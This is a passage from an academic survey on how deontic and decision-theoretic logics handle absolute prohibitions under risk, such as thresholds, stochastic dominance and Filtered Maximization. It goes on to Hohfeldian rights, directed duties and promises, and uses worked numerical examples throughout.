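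In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a doctor who must choose among three medicines. Each would cure the patient's otherwise fatal disease, but each may also cause a fatal reaction.

| Medicine | Chance of a fatal reaction | Expected value if a death is worth −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −∞ |
| Second | 0.01 | −∞ |
| Third | 0.00000001 | −∞ |

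The doctor clearly ought to give the third medicine. But −∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still −∞, so the three medicines tie. Lee-Stronach points out that the rule of maximising expected value permits any option that no other option beats, so it allows the doctor to give any of the three. This contradicts some philosophers' description of the case as a dilemma in which every option is forbidden.

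Infinite disvalue is also far too strict when one option carries no risk. Suppose Ann could drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone on the way. If killing someone has infinite disvalue and staying at home carries no risk, she ought to stay at home, however many people's headaches she could relieve. The problem gets worse if fulfilling an absolute duty is infinitely good. Tarsney notes that if every option has some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty and some chance of violating one, every expected value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

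These results show that Expected Act Utilitarianism could not express absolute prohibitions even if it allowed infinite values. They are not consequences of the logic itself, which does not allow infinite values.

### How sure is sure enough?

Someone who accepts an absolute prohibition could instead say how likely a violation must be before the prohibition applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. One is that any chance is enough, but this would forbid almost everything. A person who must never risk breaking a promise could hardly act, because any act might break a promise she has forgotten.

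If a prohibition on killing covers only acts that are certain to kill, it almost never applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a case by Frank Jackson in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. Because she isn't certain that B will kill, the prohibition does not forbid her to give it.

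The remaining answer is a threshold somewhere between these extremes. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, tested it with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The moral theory in question permits killing someone who is deliberately attacking others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident, and nobody knows which this skier is doing. (The co-author is Michael Smith, not Martin Smith.)

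Suppose the prohibition lapses if the chance that the skier is guilty is at least 0.95. Suppose also that a second skier, on another slope, is about to kill a different group of ten. Each skier has a 0.95 chance of being guilty, independently of the other.

| Choice | Chance of killing no innocent person | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot only the first skier | 0.95 | Yes |
| Shoot only the second skier | 0.95 | Yes |
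| Shoot both | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | No |

Each shot, considered alone, is required because it saves ten people, but shooting both is forbidden. These verdicts violate the principle of agglomeration, which holds in both Horty's logic and Expected Act Utilitarianism. If the agent ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, then she ought to shoot both, and she cannot also have a duty not to. So no assignment of values can produce all three verdicts at one moment.

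Adding a threshold to the logic need not produce a contradiction, however. Suppose the agent makes both decisions at once, so that she has four choices: shoot neither skier, only the first, only the second, or both. The threshold rules out shooting both. The best remaining choices are to shoot exactly one skier, so she ought to shoot one but has no duty to shoot either one in particular. Agglomeration still holds because the logic applies to the four combined choices, not to each shot separately. The drawback is that ten people die whom she would have had a duty to save if the other ten had not been in danger.

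### Whose risk counts?

Adding up risks in this way becomes much harder to accept when there are many decisions. Huemer gives the example of criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely forbidden to impose more than a 5 per cent risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of that limit. Over a million convictions close to that standard, courts would still punish about 50 innocent people. They would be practically certain to punish at least one, so the whole practice would be forbidden.

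Counting only the risks that a particular agent has imposed also leads to odd results. A juror who had never convicted anyone could convict if 95 per cent sure of guilt. One who had already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would have to be about 99 per cent sure. The right standard of proof for a defendant would therefore depend on which jurors heard the case.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that if a constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, the threshold applies to the risk to that individual, not to the total. Each skier can object to the 5 per cent chance that he is innocent and will be killed. The 9.75 per cent figure is the chance that at least one of them is innocent, not a risk that either of them faces. Shooting both is then permissible, as shooting each one is, so the verdicts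 agglomerate.

Huemer objects that such a rule ignores how many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier fighting a just war who can end it with any of three tactics, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take. Suppose the highest permissible risk of wrongly killing any particular person is 10 per cent.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
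|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who have a 10% chance of all being non-combatants | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, each with a million non-combatants, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

If the soldier had only the first and third tactics, he would have to destroy a city. The threshold could also still permit each of two acts that endanger the same person while forbidding them together. An individual threshold therefore cannot be the only limit on risk, although it might be one of several.

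Huemer responds by giving up lexical priority. If a certain violation counts against an act with finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. Suppose saving each group of ten people counts as 10 and killing an innocent person counts as −100. One shot with a 5% chance of killing an innocent person then has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, and two such shots have an expected value of 10. If killing an innocent person counts as −300 instead, the expected values are −5 and −10. In both cases, the two shots together get the same verdict as each shot alone. Lazar also uses finite values, but Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about constraints, since a large enough benefit can outweigh even a certain killing.

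### A threshold from the ranking alone

Even if a threshold gave consistent verdicts, it might seem arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 0.28 chance forbidden. He derives a threshold from the principle of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for at least one level, a higher chance.

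For example, suppose one ticket pays 1 dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 2 dollars if it lands tails. The first pays more on heads and the second pays more on tails, so neither dominates the other in Horty's sense. But both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least 1 dollar, and only the second has any chance of paying 2, so the second stochastically dominates the first.

In Tarsney's main case, a man has tickets for a game but dimly remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He cannot reach her to ask. He believes that keeping a promise is better than anything else he could do, and that breaking one is worse. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5.

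| | He promised | He did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | Best | 5 |
| Go to the game | Worst | 20 |

If there is a 0.5 chance that he promised, painting and going to the game each have a 0.5 chance of a result worth at least 20. Painting is certain to have a result worth at least 5, while the game has only a 0.5 chance of one, and only painting could have the best result. Painting therefore stochastically dominates going to the game. If the chance that he promised drops to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of a result worth at least 20, compared with 0.49 for painting, so painting no longer dominates.

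The threshold of 0.5 follows from the order of the four results, so nobody has to decide how much worse a broken promise is than a missed game. The threshold can vary with the case. For example, if there is a one in three chance that his team will lose, which would make the game worth −10, he ought to paint once the chance that he promised reaches 0.4.

A limit of 0.5 might be reasonable for small promises, but it is alarming for serious wrongs. Stochastic dominance alone would not forbid a judge to punish a defendant who had a 0.49 chance of being innocent. It also sets the same limit for a white lie as for a killing. Tarsney replies that agents may be subject to stricter principles as well, so the argument establishes only a minimum level of caution. He concedes that making the limit stricter for more serious wrongs leads back towards finite weights and expected value.

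He also answers the problem of the two skiers differently. In his view, constraints apply to one choice at a time, and the status of a combination of choices depends on the status of each choice in it. If the agent ought to fire each shot, she ought to fire both, even though the combined risk exceeds the threshold. This preserves agglomeration because he does not apply the threshold to the combination.

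Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this and imagined a shooter skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney thinks that she would still be making two choices, because she could have killed either skier without the other. But if her only options are to shoot both or neither, she makes a single choice, which exceeds the threshold. On his view, she may kill both with one bullet only if she could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive. It is also awkward to express in stit logic, where killing both with one bullet is a single choice whatever the alternatives are.

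Tarsney accepts this drawback because he thinks the other ways of defending absolute prohibitions are worse. Suppose someone is permitted to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. It seems that she may then take 1,000 such risks over her life, each to save a different ten, and that she may equally take them all at once by pressing one button. Now suppose the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the 1,000 people she endangers are innocent. If she may still press the button, she may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. An absolutist has to reject some step in this argument, and Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step from many separate choices to a single choice.

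### One drive to the pharmacy

Other philosophers have changed how values and probabilities combine. Their rules are easiest to compare if Ann can choose between three cars to fetch the painkillers. Her well-maintained car has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, a car with failing brakes has a 1 in 20 chance, and a self-driving car has a 1 in 10 billion chance. Someone who gives life lexical priority over headaches but wants to live normally would presumably want Ann to refuse the car with failing brakes, however many headaches she could relieve. They would let her take the well-maintained car to relieve one headache, but would want her to prefer the self-driving car if it had no other disadvantage.

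| Rule | Failing brakes, to relieve any number of headaches | Well-maintained car, to relieve one headache | Well-maintained or self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite disvalue | Forbidden | Forbidden | Tie |
| Finite weight | Permitted for enough headaches | Permitted | Self-driving |
| Lexical values | Forbidden | Forbidden | Self-driving |
| Lexical values, ignoring negligible risks | Forbidden | Permitted | Tie |
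| Lexical values, ignoring abnormal outcomes | Forbidden | Permitted | Tie |
| Capped benefits | Forbidden | Permitted | Self-driving |
| Filtered Maximization | Forbidden | Permitted | Self-driving |

**Lexical values.** Lee-Stronach replaces each number with a list of numbers, as in Melvin Hausner's vector-valued systems. A death has the value ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache has the value ⟨0, −1⟩. To compare two acts, Ann calculates the expected value of each entry. She then compares the first entries, and the second only if the first are equal, much as a dictionary orders words. This solves the doctor's problem, because the medicines now score ⟨−0.2, 0⟩, ⟨−0.01, 0⟩ and ⟨−0.00000001, 0⟩, and the third is best. But driving the well-maintained car also scores ⟨−0.00000001, 0⟩, which ranks below the ⟨0, −1⟩ for staying at home, because any increase in the risk of a death, however small, still outweighs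 every headache.

**Ignoring negligible risks.** Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith both make it permissible for Ann to drive by letting her leave out sufficiently improbable outcomes before she calculates. If she may ignore risks below 1 in 50 million, driving the well-maintained car scores ⟨0, 0⟩ and ranks above staying at home. She may not drive the car with failing brakes, because its 1 in 20 risk remains in the calculation.

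But whether a risk counts as negligible can depend on how Ann divides up the outcomes. Suppose she has no car but has a pile of 100 million pills that look alike. Ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10 million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million and Ann may ignore them all. If she also treats each harmless pill separately, she may ignore every possible result of handing one over, which leaves no outcomes for calculating an expected value. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring an outcome only when it is much less probable than the most likely one. Smith replies that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones are ignored.

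The problem would remain even if everyone agreed on one correct way to divide outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two military commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.004 chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. If the commanders may ignore outcomes with a probability below 0.003, Boris may not fire but Doris may, because her two possible disasters have different death tolls and each has a probability of only 0.002.

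Barrington also points out that ignored risks cannot affect anything else, so Ann is indifferent between the well-maintained car and the self-driving one, although the second is 100 times safer. She would still be indifferent if an accident in one car would kill thousands of people and an accident in the other only one.

**Ignoring abnormal outcomes.** Smith proposes using probabilities to calculate expected values but a different measure to decide which outcomes Ann may ignore. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need explaining. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. If Ann takes a pill at random from a pile containing one poisoned pill and gets the poisoned one, that needs no special explanation. She may therefore ignore the fatal accident but not the poisoned pill,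 even if each has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

Unlike probability, abnormality doesn't shrink when an outcome is divided. Smith gives the example of someone who spends an hour without protection among people with a contagious illness and has a 0.8 chance of catching it. The chance of catching it in any particular second is tiny, but catching it then would be no more abnormal than catching it at some point in the hour. "X or Y" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of X and Y, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. At least one outcome is always fully normal, so Ann can never ignore every outcome.

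Under the same rule, if a fatal accident is abnormal enough to ignore for each of 100 million careful drives, so is a fatal accident on at least one of them. Yet if the drives are independent, the probability of at least one fatal accident is about 0.63. The rule makes judgments about single risks agree with judgments about their combination, but it has the disturbing consequence that an official planning for all those drives could ignore a death that will probably happen. It also treats the drive and the pill differently, although they are equally dangerous. If no number of headaches can outweigh a risk that Ann may not ignore, she must leave her friend in pain rather than hand over a pill from a pile that contains one poisoned pill.

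**Capped benefits.** Another approach keeps ordinary numbers but caps the total value of good consequences. Suppose a killing has a value of −10 million, and relieving headaches can never be worth more than 1,000 in total because each additional headache counts for less. Then relieving headaches, however many there are, can't justify a risk of killing greater than 1 in 10,000. Ann may take the well-maintained car, where the risk of killing has an expected value of −0.1, but not the one with failing brakes, where it has an expected value of −500,000.

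Of the rules in the table, only this rule and finite weights can serve as value functions in Expected Act Utilitarianism without changing the logic. But benefits close to the cap count for almost nothing. Barrington imagines a charity president who will save 5 million lives by getting to work. He can go in an ordinary car or in one that costs a dollar more but removes enough carbon from the air to save one more life. If the value of saving lives is capped, the first 5 million may bring the total so close to the cap that the extra life is worth less than the dollar.

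Barrington's own rule, **Filtered Maximization**, uses two expected values for each act. The first, which he calls duty value, counts only violations of duty. The agent rules out any act whose expected duty value is below a set minimum, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value overall. Suppose a killing is worth −10 million, a headache is worth −1, and the minimum duty value is −1,000.

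| Choice | Expected duty value | Passes? | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | Yes | −1 |
| Failing brakes | −500,000 | No | Not considered |
| Well-maintained car | −0.1 | Yes | −0.1 |
| Self-driving car | −0.001 | Yes | −0.001 |

Ann ought to take the self-driving car or, if there isn't one, the well-maintained car. The rule counts even small risks, so its verdict depends on how probable a violation is and how many people would die. An act that might kill one person fails if the chance is above 1 in 10,000, and one that might kill two fails if it is above 1 in 20,000. When an agent's duties are ranked by priority, Barrington adds a separate filter for each level. The rule has the same two-step structure as the side-constraint view, but its first step also covers acts that only might break a constraint.

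Barrington shows that no assignment of values and probabilities makes this rule equivalent to maximising expected value. The rule breaks Independence, the principle that Ann should prefer A to B exactly when she prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, with everything else equal. Suppose Ann can relieve a million headaches only by driving the car with failing brakes, which the rule forbids. She can also enter a lottery that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing her to the drive and otherwise leaves her at home. The lottery reduces the risk of a killing to 1 in 20,000, so its expected duty value is −500 and the rule permits it. It is also better overall than staying at home, since it relieves an expected 1,000 headaches for an expected loss of 500. Ann therefore ought to enter the lottery, even though she would be forbidden to choose the drive directly.

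Filtered Maximization also faces the problem of the two skiers. Suppose Ann can enter three such lotteries, each to help a different million people. Each lottery passes on its own, with a duty value of −500, but the three together have a duty value of −1,500 and fail. The rule also gives no guidance when every available act fails, a case Barrington leaves for another theory.

### Is a risk a fraction of a wrong?

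Filtered Maximization and most of the other rules multiply the badness of a violation by its probability. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that this misdescribes what deontological rules are about. Multiplying makes sense for an investor, who wants as much money as possible and can compare expected returns. A person who refuses to lie because lies are disrespectful is not trying to maximise honesty or respect, so it is unclear what the product of a lie's badness and its probability would measure. A statement with a 10 per cent chance of being a lie need not be a tenth as disrespectful as a lie, and may not be disrespectful at all.

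Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities matter. He imagines a driver taking food to a town with a famine, whose only quick route crosses farmland where children sometimes play out of his sight. The driver may not cross when children are likely to be there, but he ought to at harvest time, when the farmers strictly keep them away. Tenenbaum explains this by treating the two drives as different kinds of act. In the first, the driver seriously endangers children. In the second, he is confident that he will harm nobody, although he cannot guarantee the children's safety. A rule can forbid the first kind of act and allow the second, just as a rule of self-defence can forbid seriously endangering a bystander but allow trivial risks to one.

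Tenenbaum supports this with cases in which small differences in probability seem not to matter. Suppose three people are drowning in each of two bays, and a rescuer has a 0.98 chance of reaching one bay in time and a 0.97 chance of reaching the other. Maximising expected value requires her to go to the first, because she would save an expected 2.94 people there and 2.91 in the other. Tenenbaum thinks she may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance. Treating close values as equal doesn't explain well why she may do so. With 100 people in each bay, the difference is one expected life, but a coin toss seems no less fair.

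Permissions cause a further problem. Many deontologists think that someone may give up her dinner to save one person but doesn't have to, and that the same is true if she could save two. If being permitted to do either means that both are equally good, keeping her dinner would be exactly as good as saving one and as saving two. Saving one would then be as good as saving two. But she isn't permitted to save only one when she could save two instead.

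This objection is mainly about explanation. Tenenbaum allows that a complicated enough function of probabilities and values might match every correct verdict, but thinks it would only reproduce judgments that people make on other grounds. A pragmatic consequentializer can accept that. The objection also has a practical drawback, because "seriously endangers" has a vague boundary. A driver can often tell whether he is seriously endangering someone, but a person who programs a vehicle has to specify when it should turn back.

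### Duties with a probability inside them

The logic of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoids some of these problems because it can state duties to guarantee a probability, such as the 0.75 that their delivery drone had to meet. Nobody has to compare the badness of an accident with that of a late delivery, so infinite values aren't needed. The duty also permits some risk without making every small risk decisive.

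Duties of this form also agglomerate without contradiction. Suppose Ann has promised to visit one friend on Monday and another on Tuesday, and ought to give each visit at least a 0.95 chance of taking place. By agglomeration, she ought to ensure that each visit has at least that chance. It does not follow that she ought to have a 0.95 chance of making both visits. If her trains are independent and each has exactly a 0.95 chance of getting her there, her chance of making both visits is 0.9025, and she has still done everything the two duties require.

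She could instead have a single duty to give the pair of visits a 0.95 chance, which would require a chance of about 0.975 for each. In the two-skier argument, considering the shots separately presupposes a separate duty for each, while considering them together presupposes a single duty covering both. These are different formulas in the logic, and an agent can have one duty without the other. Someone who agrees with Aboodi, Borer and Enoch that constraints depend on what each individual can object to has a reason to choose separate duties.

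The logic does not show which formula is right, and a fixed probability gives much weaker protection if it applies to each act than if it applies to a whole series. A drone with a 0.75 chance of avoiding a playground on each flight has only about a 0.06 chance of avoiding it on all of ten independent flights. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that this difficulty is general for theories that forbid an act purely because of its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, whatever the alternatives are. If such a theory gives a verdict on every act, permits some acts that might violate a constraint, and forbids some that are not certain to violate one, it cannot also treat a series of small risks in the same way as a single act with the same total risk. The proof assumes that agents can face enough different combinations of risks.

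Lee-Stronach thinks that few moral theories are of this type, because most can take the alternatives into account. They might forbid an act only if some other available act would be less wrong. The drone would then have to avoid the playground as reliably as it could. No one would need to choose a threshold, but the drone could no longer give up some reliability for faster deliveries, as a threshold would allow.

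*Morality Under Risk* proposes that a public official should ignore risks below whichever threshold would have the best expected results if she followed it as a general rule, given the stakes, the quality of her information and the time she has. In the paper's example, lives have lexical priority over convenience, so convenience can only break ties. The official may still ignore small risks, because attending to every remote possibility would make her worse at protecting people.

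This method derives the figure from values, but it suits a limit on attention better than a limit on what one person may do to another. The drone's designers meant the second kind of limit when they said that the figure should reflect how much risk the people affected will accept. An expected-value calculation can show how much each figure would delay deliveries, but not how much risk the children's parents should have to accept, unless someone has already decided how to weigh their objections against those delays.

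## Rights and promises as duties owed to someone

If the parents agreed, on their children's behalf, to let the drone fly over the playground, its flights would no longer violate the children's rights. The hospital could not give that permission, however carefully it weighed the risks. A right often gives someone the power to permit what it would otherwise rule out, which a prohibition alone does not do.

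The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed a vocabulary for such control in the 1910s. According to *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026), he found that lawyers were using the word "right" for different concepts without noticing. He distinguished four of them and paired each with the position of another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights describes this system as widely accepted as an account of the form of rights, which is a separate matter from what rights do for their holders.

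| Ann's position towards Ben | What it means | Ben's position towards Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ben owes Ann a duty | Duty |
| Privilege | Ann does not owe Ben a duty to refrain | No-claim |
| Power | Ann can change Ben's claims, duties or other positions | Liability |
| Immunity | Ben cannot change Ann's positions | Disability |

*Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (Markovich 2019) gives the example of a landowner, who has a claim that other people stay off the land, a privilege to walk across it and a power to sell it. Hohfeld was writing about law, but the same distinctions apply to morality. *The Realm of Rights* (Thomson 1990) is mainly about moral rights, but it also mentions Thomson's right that her neighbours not leave garbage outside her house except on Wednesdays, which she has only because the law gives it to her.

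A person who waives a claim uses a power. A boxer who agrees to a match gives up her claim that her opponent not hit her, but keeps a similar claim against each spectator. She can do this because, on Hohfeld's account, a right against everyone is a set of similar claims, one against each person. Ben's right not to be killed therefore includes a claim against Ann and a separate claim against Walt.

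### The same duty, owed to different people

Hohfeld imagined a man, X, who owns a salad and makes a contract with Y never to eat it. X now owes Y a duty not to eat the salad, but he owes no such duty to A, with whom he has no contract. If he eats it, he wrongs Y and not A, and only Y can release him from the duty.

In stit logic, X's duty becomes "X ought to see to it that he does not eat the salad". Suppose that X had made the contract with A instead. His choices, the histories they leave open and the values of those histories could all be the same. Only these affect whether X has a duty in Horty's logic or in Expected Act Utilitarianism, so his present duties would be the same too, even though he would wrong a different person by eating the salad.

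Naming a person in the description of a duty does not specify whom the duty is owed to. "Ann ought to see to it that Ben gets 10 dollars" mentions Ben, but Ann may have this duty because she promised Dora that she would pay him. In that case, Ann owes the duty to Dora, and Dora rather than Ben can release her from the promise.

A logician cannot reliably work out who holds a claim from whose welfare the duty protects, because Y may have a claim that X leave the salad alone even if Y gains nothing from it. Using welfare as the guide would suit interest theorists, who hold that rights protect their holders' interests. Will theorists instead emphasise the holder's control over the duty.

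*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) formalises Alan Gewirth's moral theory and defines claim rights without using directed duties. A person has a right to something if and only if it is obligatory that nobody interfere with that person's having it. The right-holder appears only in the description of what others must leave alone. A rule that nobody may move a statue has much the same form, although nobody owes the statue anything. The definition also gives the right-holder no way to waive the right.

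### Sen's goal rights

In 1982 Amartya Sen proposed treating rights as goals. A goal-rights system ranks outcomes partly by whether rights are fulfilled or violated, and people choose acts in light of that ranking. Unlike the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick described, it can also count welfare and other goods, and it can rank outcomes differently for different agents.

Suppose Walt plans to beat Dora, and Ann can find out where only by reading Ben's private letters without his consent. If she finds out, she can warn Dora. Let violating Ben's privacy have a value of −3 and the beating −10. Reading the letters then has a value of −3 and leaving them alone −10, so Ann ought to read them.

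This approach keeps several features of rights. Reading the letters is bad even if Ben never finds out, so his right matters for its own sake. Serious violations count for more than minor ones. Dora's right also gives Ann a reason to protect her, whereas a side constraint only limits what Ann may do herself. Many people will think Ann should read the letters, which a strict side constraint would forbid. If Ann's ranking weights her own violations four times as heavily, reading the letters is worth −12 and she ought not to read them. Goal rights can therefore also include a constraint, though a large enough threat to Dora would outweigh it.

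The values used with goal rights do not show who holds the claim, since they would be the same if the letters belonged to Clara. Consent can be included in the ranking, because reading the letters with Ben's permission would violate no right and so have a value of 0. But whoever assigns the values must already know that Ben's permission makes this difference and Dora's does not. The values then reflect the result of a waiver but do not show who had the power to give it.

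*Rights* reviews a debate between followers of Sen's approach and those who treat rights as properties of game forms. A game form, much like a stit tree without a value function, specifies what each person can choose and what follows from each combination of choices, but not how good the results are. On the game-form, or "procedural", view, Ben's right to privacy consists in his being able to decide whether anyone reads his letters, so nobody has to rank what happens if Ann reads them.

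Sen objected that the procedural view is inflexible because it forbids trading one rights violation off against another. *Rights* replies that the ban makes sense on a contractarian view, because people agreeing on a set of rights might not want their claims to depend on a stranger's calculation of the total. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks that rights matter because violating them makes the world worse.

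### Logics that name the claim-holder

Some logicians explicitly represent the direction of a duty, meaning who owes it to whom. In Markovich's notation, O with the subscript x→y means that x owes y a duty. "Ben has a claim that Ann pay him" is then equivalent to "Ann owes Ben a duty to pay him". Earlier work by Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl mostly left out the person to whom the duty is owed, a defect that logicians call the loss of direction.

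Markovich also treats privileges as directed. X has no privilege to eat the salad as far as Y is concerned, but he has one as far as A is concerned. A logic limited to "X ought not to eat the salad" cannot express this difference.

In these models, each ordered pair of people has its own set of ideal worlds. Ann owes Ben whatever is true in all the worlds that are ideal for her duties to him. She can therefore owe Ben a duty to open a window and Dora a duty to leave it shut. She cannot owe Ben both duties, because each pair of people must have at least one ideal world, and the window cannot be both open and shut in the same world.

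Markovich defines an undirected duty as one owed to everybody. On that definition, X has no undirected duty to leave the salad alone, because he owes the duty only to Y. Horty's operator also has no direction, but it expresses what X ought to do overall. Adding or deleting a subscript is therefore not enough to translate between the two logics.

Rong and Ding use stit logic and write Ben's claim against Ann as "Ann ought to see to it that p", which doesn't mention Ben. In the salad example, the formula that expresses Y's claim would therefore also express a claim held by A, who has none. They acknowledge that adding a second subscript, for the person owed the duty, would be more faithful to Hohfeld. Adding the subscript is easy, but it is harder to say how duties to different people combine into what an agent ought to do all things considered, and they leave the rules for that to later work.

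### Powers and ways of imitating them

Release requires a change in someone's duties, and Rong and Ding's logic can express one because it includes time. They represent a power as

◇[a]Xφ

where ◇ means "it is possible that", [a] means "a sees to it that" and X means "at the next moment". If φ is "Ann has no duty to return the book", the formula says that a has a choice which guarantees that Ann will have no such duty at the next moment. The X is needed because a choice in this logic can change only later duties.

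Ben satisfies the formula if he can tell Ann to keep the book, but so does a vandal who can burn it. Once it is burned, Ann cannot return it. Since ought implies can in this logic, she then has no duty to return it, even though the vandal has not released her from that duty.

Rong and Ding recognise a related problem. In stit logic, ◇ normally expresses what people are physically able to do, whereas Hohfeld distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to perform the acts that exercise it. They suggest another formula, which is true if, from now on, whenever agent a does a certain kind of act, a certain duty will hold or lapse at the next moment. This formula specifies which kind of act changes the duty, but it still allows that act to be burning the book.

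Markovich excludes the vandal by limiting powers to acts that exist only because of rules, such as selling, marrying and forgiving a debt, but not burning a book. People perform these acts by making an utterance in a broad sense, which can include silently putting money on a shop counter. The right words are not enough, because the speaker must also have the power to make the change. If Markovich signed a document before witnesses transferring Trump Tower to a reader, nobody's rights would change, because the building is not hers to transfer. David Makinson made the general point that someone who acts without the necessary power has not performed the act at all, whereas someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction.

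Markovich's formula has a different weakness in that it allows trivial powers, as Markovich concedes. Roughly, Ben has a power over Ann if, necessarily, whenever he performs the relevant act, she has or lacks a certain duty or power. If Ann could never owe Ben anything, she necessarily has no duty to him after he "releases" her, so he counts as having a power even though he has changed nothing. An adequate account of release would probably have to require that the duty exist before the act and lapse afterwards, which Rong and Ding's use of time allows. It would probably also need Markovich's restriction to acts that depend on rules.

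### A promise in a tree of values

A promise is also an exercise of power, since it gives the promisor a duty and the promisee a claim. Suppose Ann can promise to help Ben move house on Saturday. If she promises, Ben can release her on Friday. One fixed value function represents the whole arrangement by assigning 3 to every history in which Ann promises, Ben does not release her and she does not help, and 5 to every other history.

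| What has happened by Saturday | Ann helps | Ann stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Ann made no promise | 5 | 5 |
| Ann promised and Ben did not release her | 5 | 3 |
| Ann promised and Ben released her | 5 | 5 |

Under the expected ought, Ann has a duty to help only in the second row. She has no duty either way about making the promise, because she can reach a history worth 5 whether she makes it or not. For the same reason, Ben may release her or hold her to it. The value of each history never changes. Promising moves Ann into a part of the tree where staying at home is worth less, and Ben can move her out of it by releasing her.

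The dominance ought gives an equally good result for Saturday but the wrong results for the earlier choices. If Ben releases Ann, every remaining history is worth 5, whereas holding her to the promise leaves open one worth 3. Releasing her therefore dominates, so on this account Ben ought to do it. Ann likewise ought not to have promised, since not promising would have left open only histories worth 5. The same mistake gave her a duty to avoid the shop where she might steal.

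Expected value can lead to a similar mistake with more realistic numbers. Suppose staying at home after a release is worth 6, because Ann can spend the day on something more valuable. Releasing her then has a higher expected value than holding her to the promise, so by this standard Ben ought to release her. But a promisee is usually allowed to insist on the promise, even if releasing the other person would be more generous. A separate ranking for Ben could preserve that option by treating the two choices as equally good.

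Even with suitable numbers, the logic does not distinguish promising from other ways of acquiring a duty. Ann's choice to light a campfire gives her a later duty to put it out, just as her choice to make a promise gives her a later duty to keep it. But she promises in order to bind herself, and she takes on the duty by communicating that intention to Ben. A logician can add a sentence such as "Ann has promised Ben" and mark the histories where it is true. The value of 3 then depends on that mark, so the rule that promises bind is used to set the values and is not derived from them.

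The tree does contain some evidence of whose claim it is, because Ben can release Ann by what he says on Friday and Dora cannot. That evidence is missing when the person who holds a claim cannot waive it. As Markovich points out, legal systems distinguish the capacity to have rights from the capacity to change them, and young children have only the first. If Ann promises a small child a story at bedtime, there may be nothing the child can do to release her. The child still has a claim to the story, but no branch of the tree shows it.

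### Abe's promise

Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If each broken promise has a value of −1, he ought to break his. Giving Abe his own ranking of outcomes can reverse this, as it did for Ann and Ben. If his own breach counts as −3 in that ranking and the others still count as −1 each, breaking his promise is worth −3 and keeping it is worth −2, so he ought to keep it.

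That ranking leaves out the people to whom the men made their promises. Suppose Abe promised Dora a lift to the airport, while Bert and Carl both made promises to Clara. Dora can release Abe from his promise, but Clara cannot, even though she would gain if he broke it. If Dora releases him, not driving her breaks no promise and is worth 0, while driving her and letting Bert and Carl break theirs is worth −2. On the same scale, Abe now ought to help Clara instead of driving Dora, although nothing about Clara's situation has changed.

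Suppose all three men made their promises to Dora, and Abe cannot reach her. She would presumably prefer one broken promise to two, other things being equal, so Abe has some reason to think she would release him. Many people would find it easier to justify breaking his promise here than when the breach benefits someone else. But the numbers are still −3 and −2, because they depend on who breaks each promise, not on who it was made to. To reflect the difference, Abe's ranking would have to distinguish a breach that protects the promisee from one that protects someone else.

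### Breaking a promise for an equal good

W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, appealed to the common view that breaking a promise is wrong even if it would do as much good as keeping it. The obvious reply is that a broken promise is itself bad. Suppose Ann has promised to help Ben on Saturday, and that helping him would do 10 units of good, as would helping Dora instead. If breaking a promise has a value of −2, helping Ben totals 10 and helping Dora totals 8, so Ann ought to help Ben.

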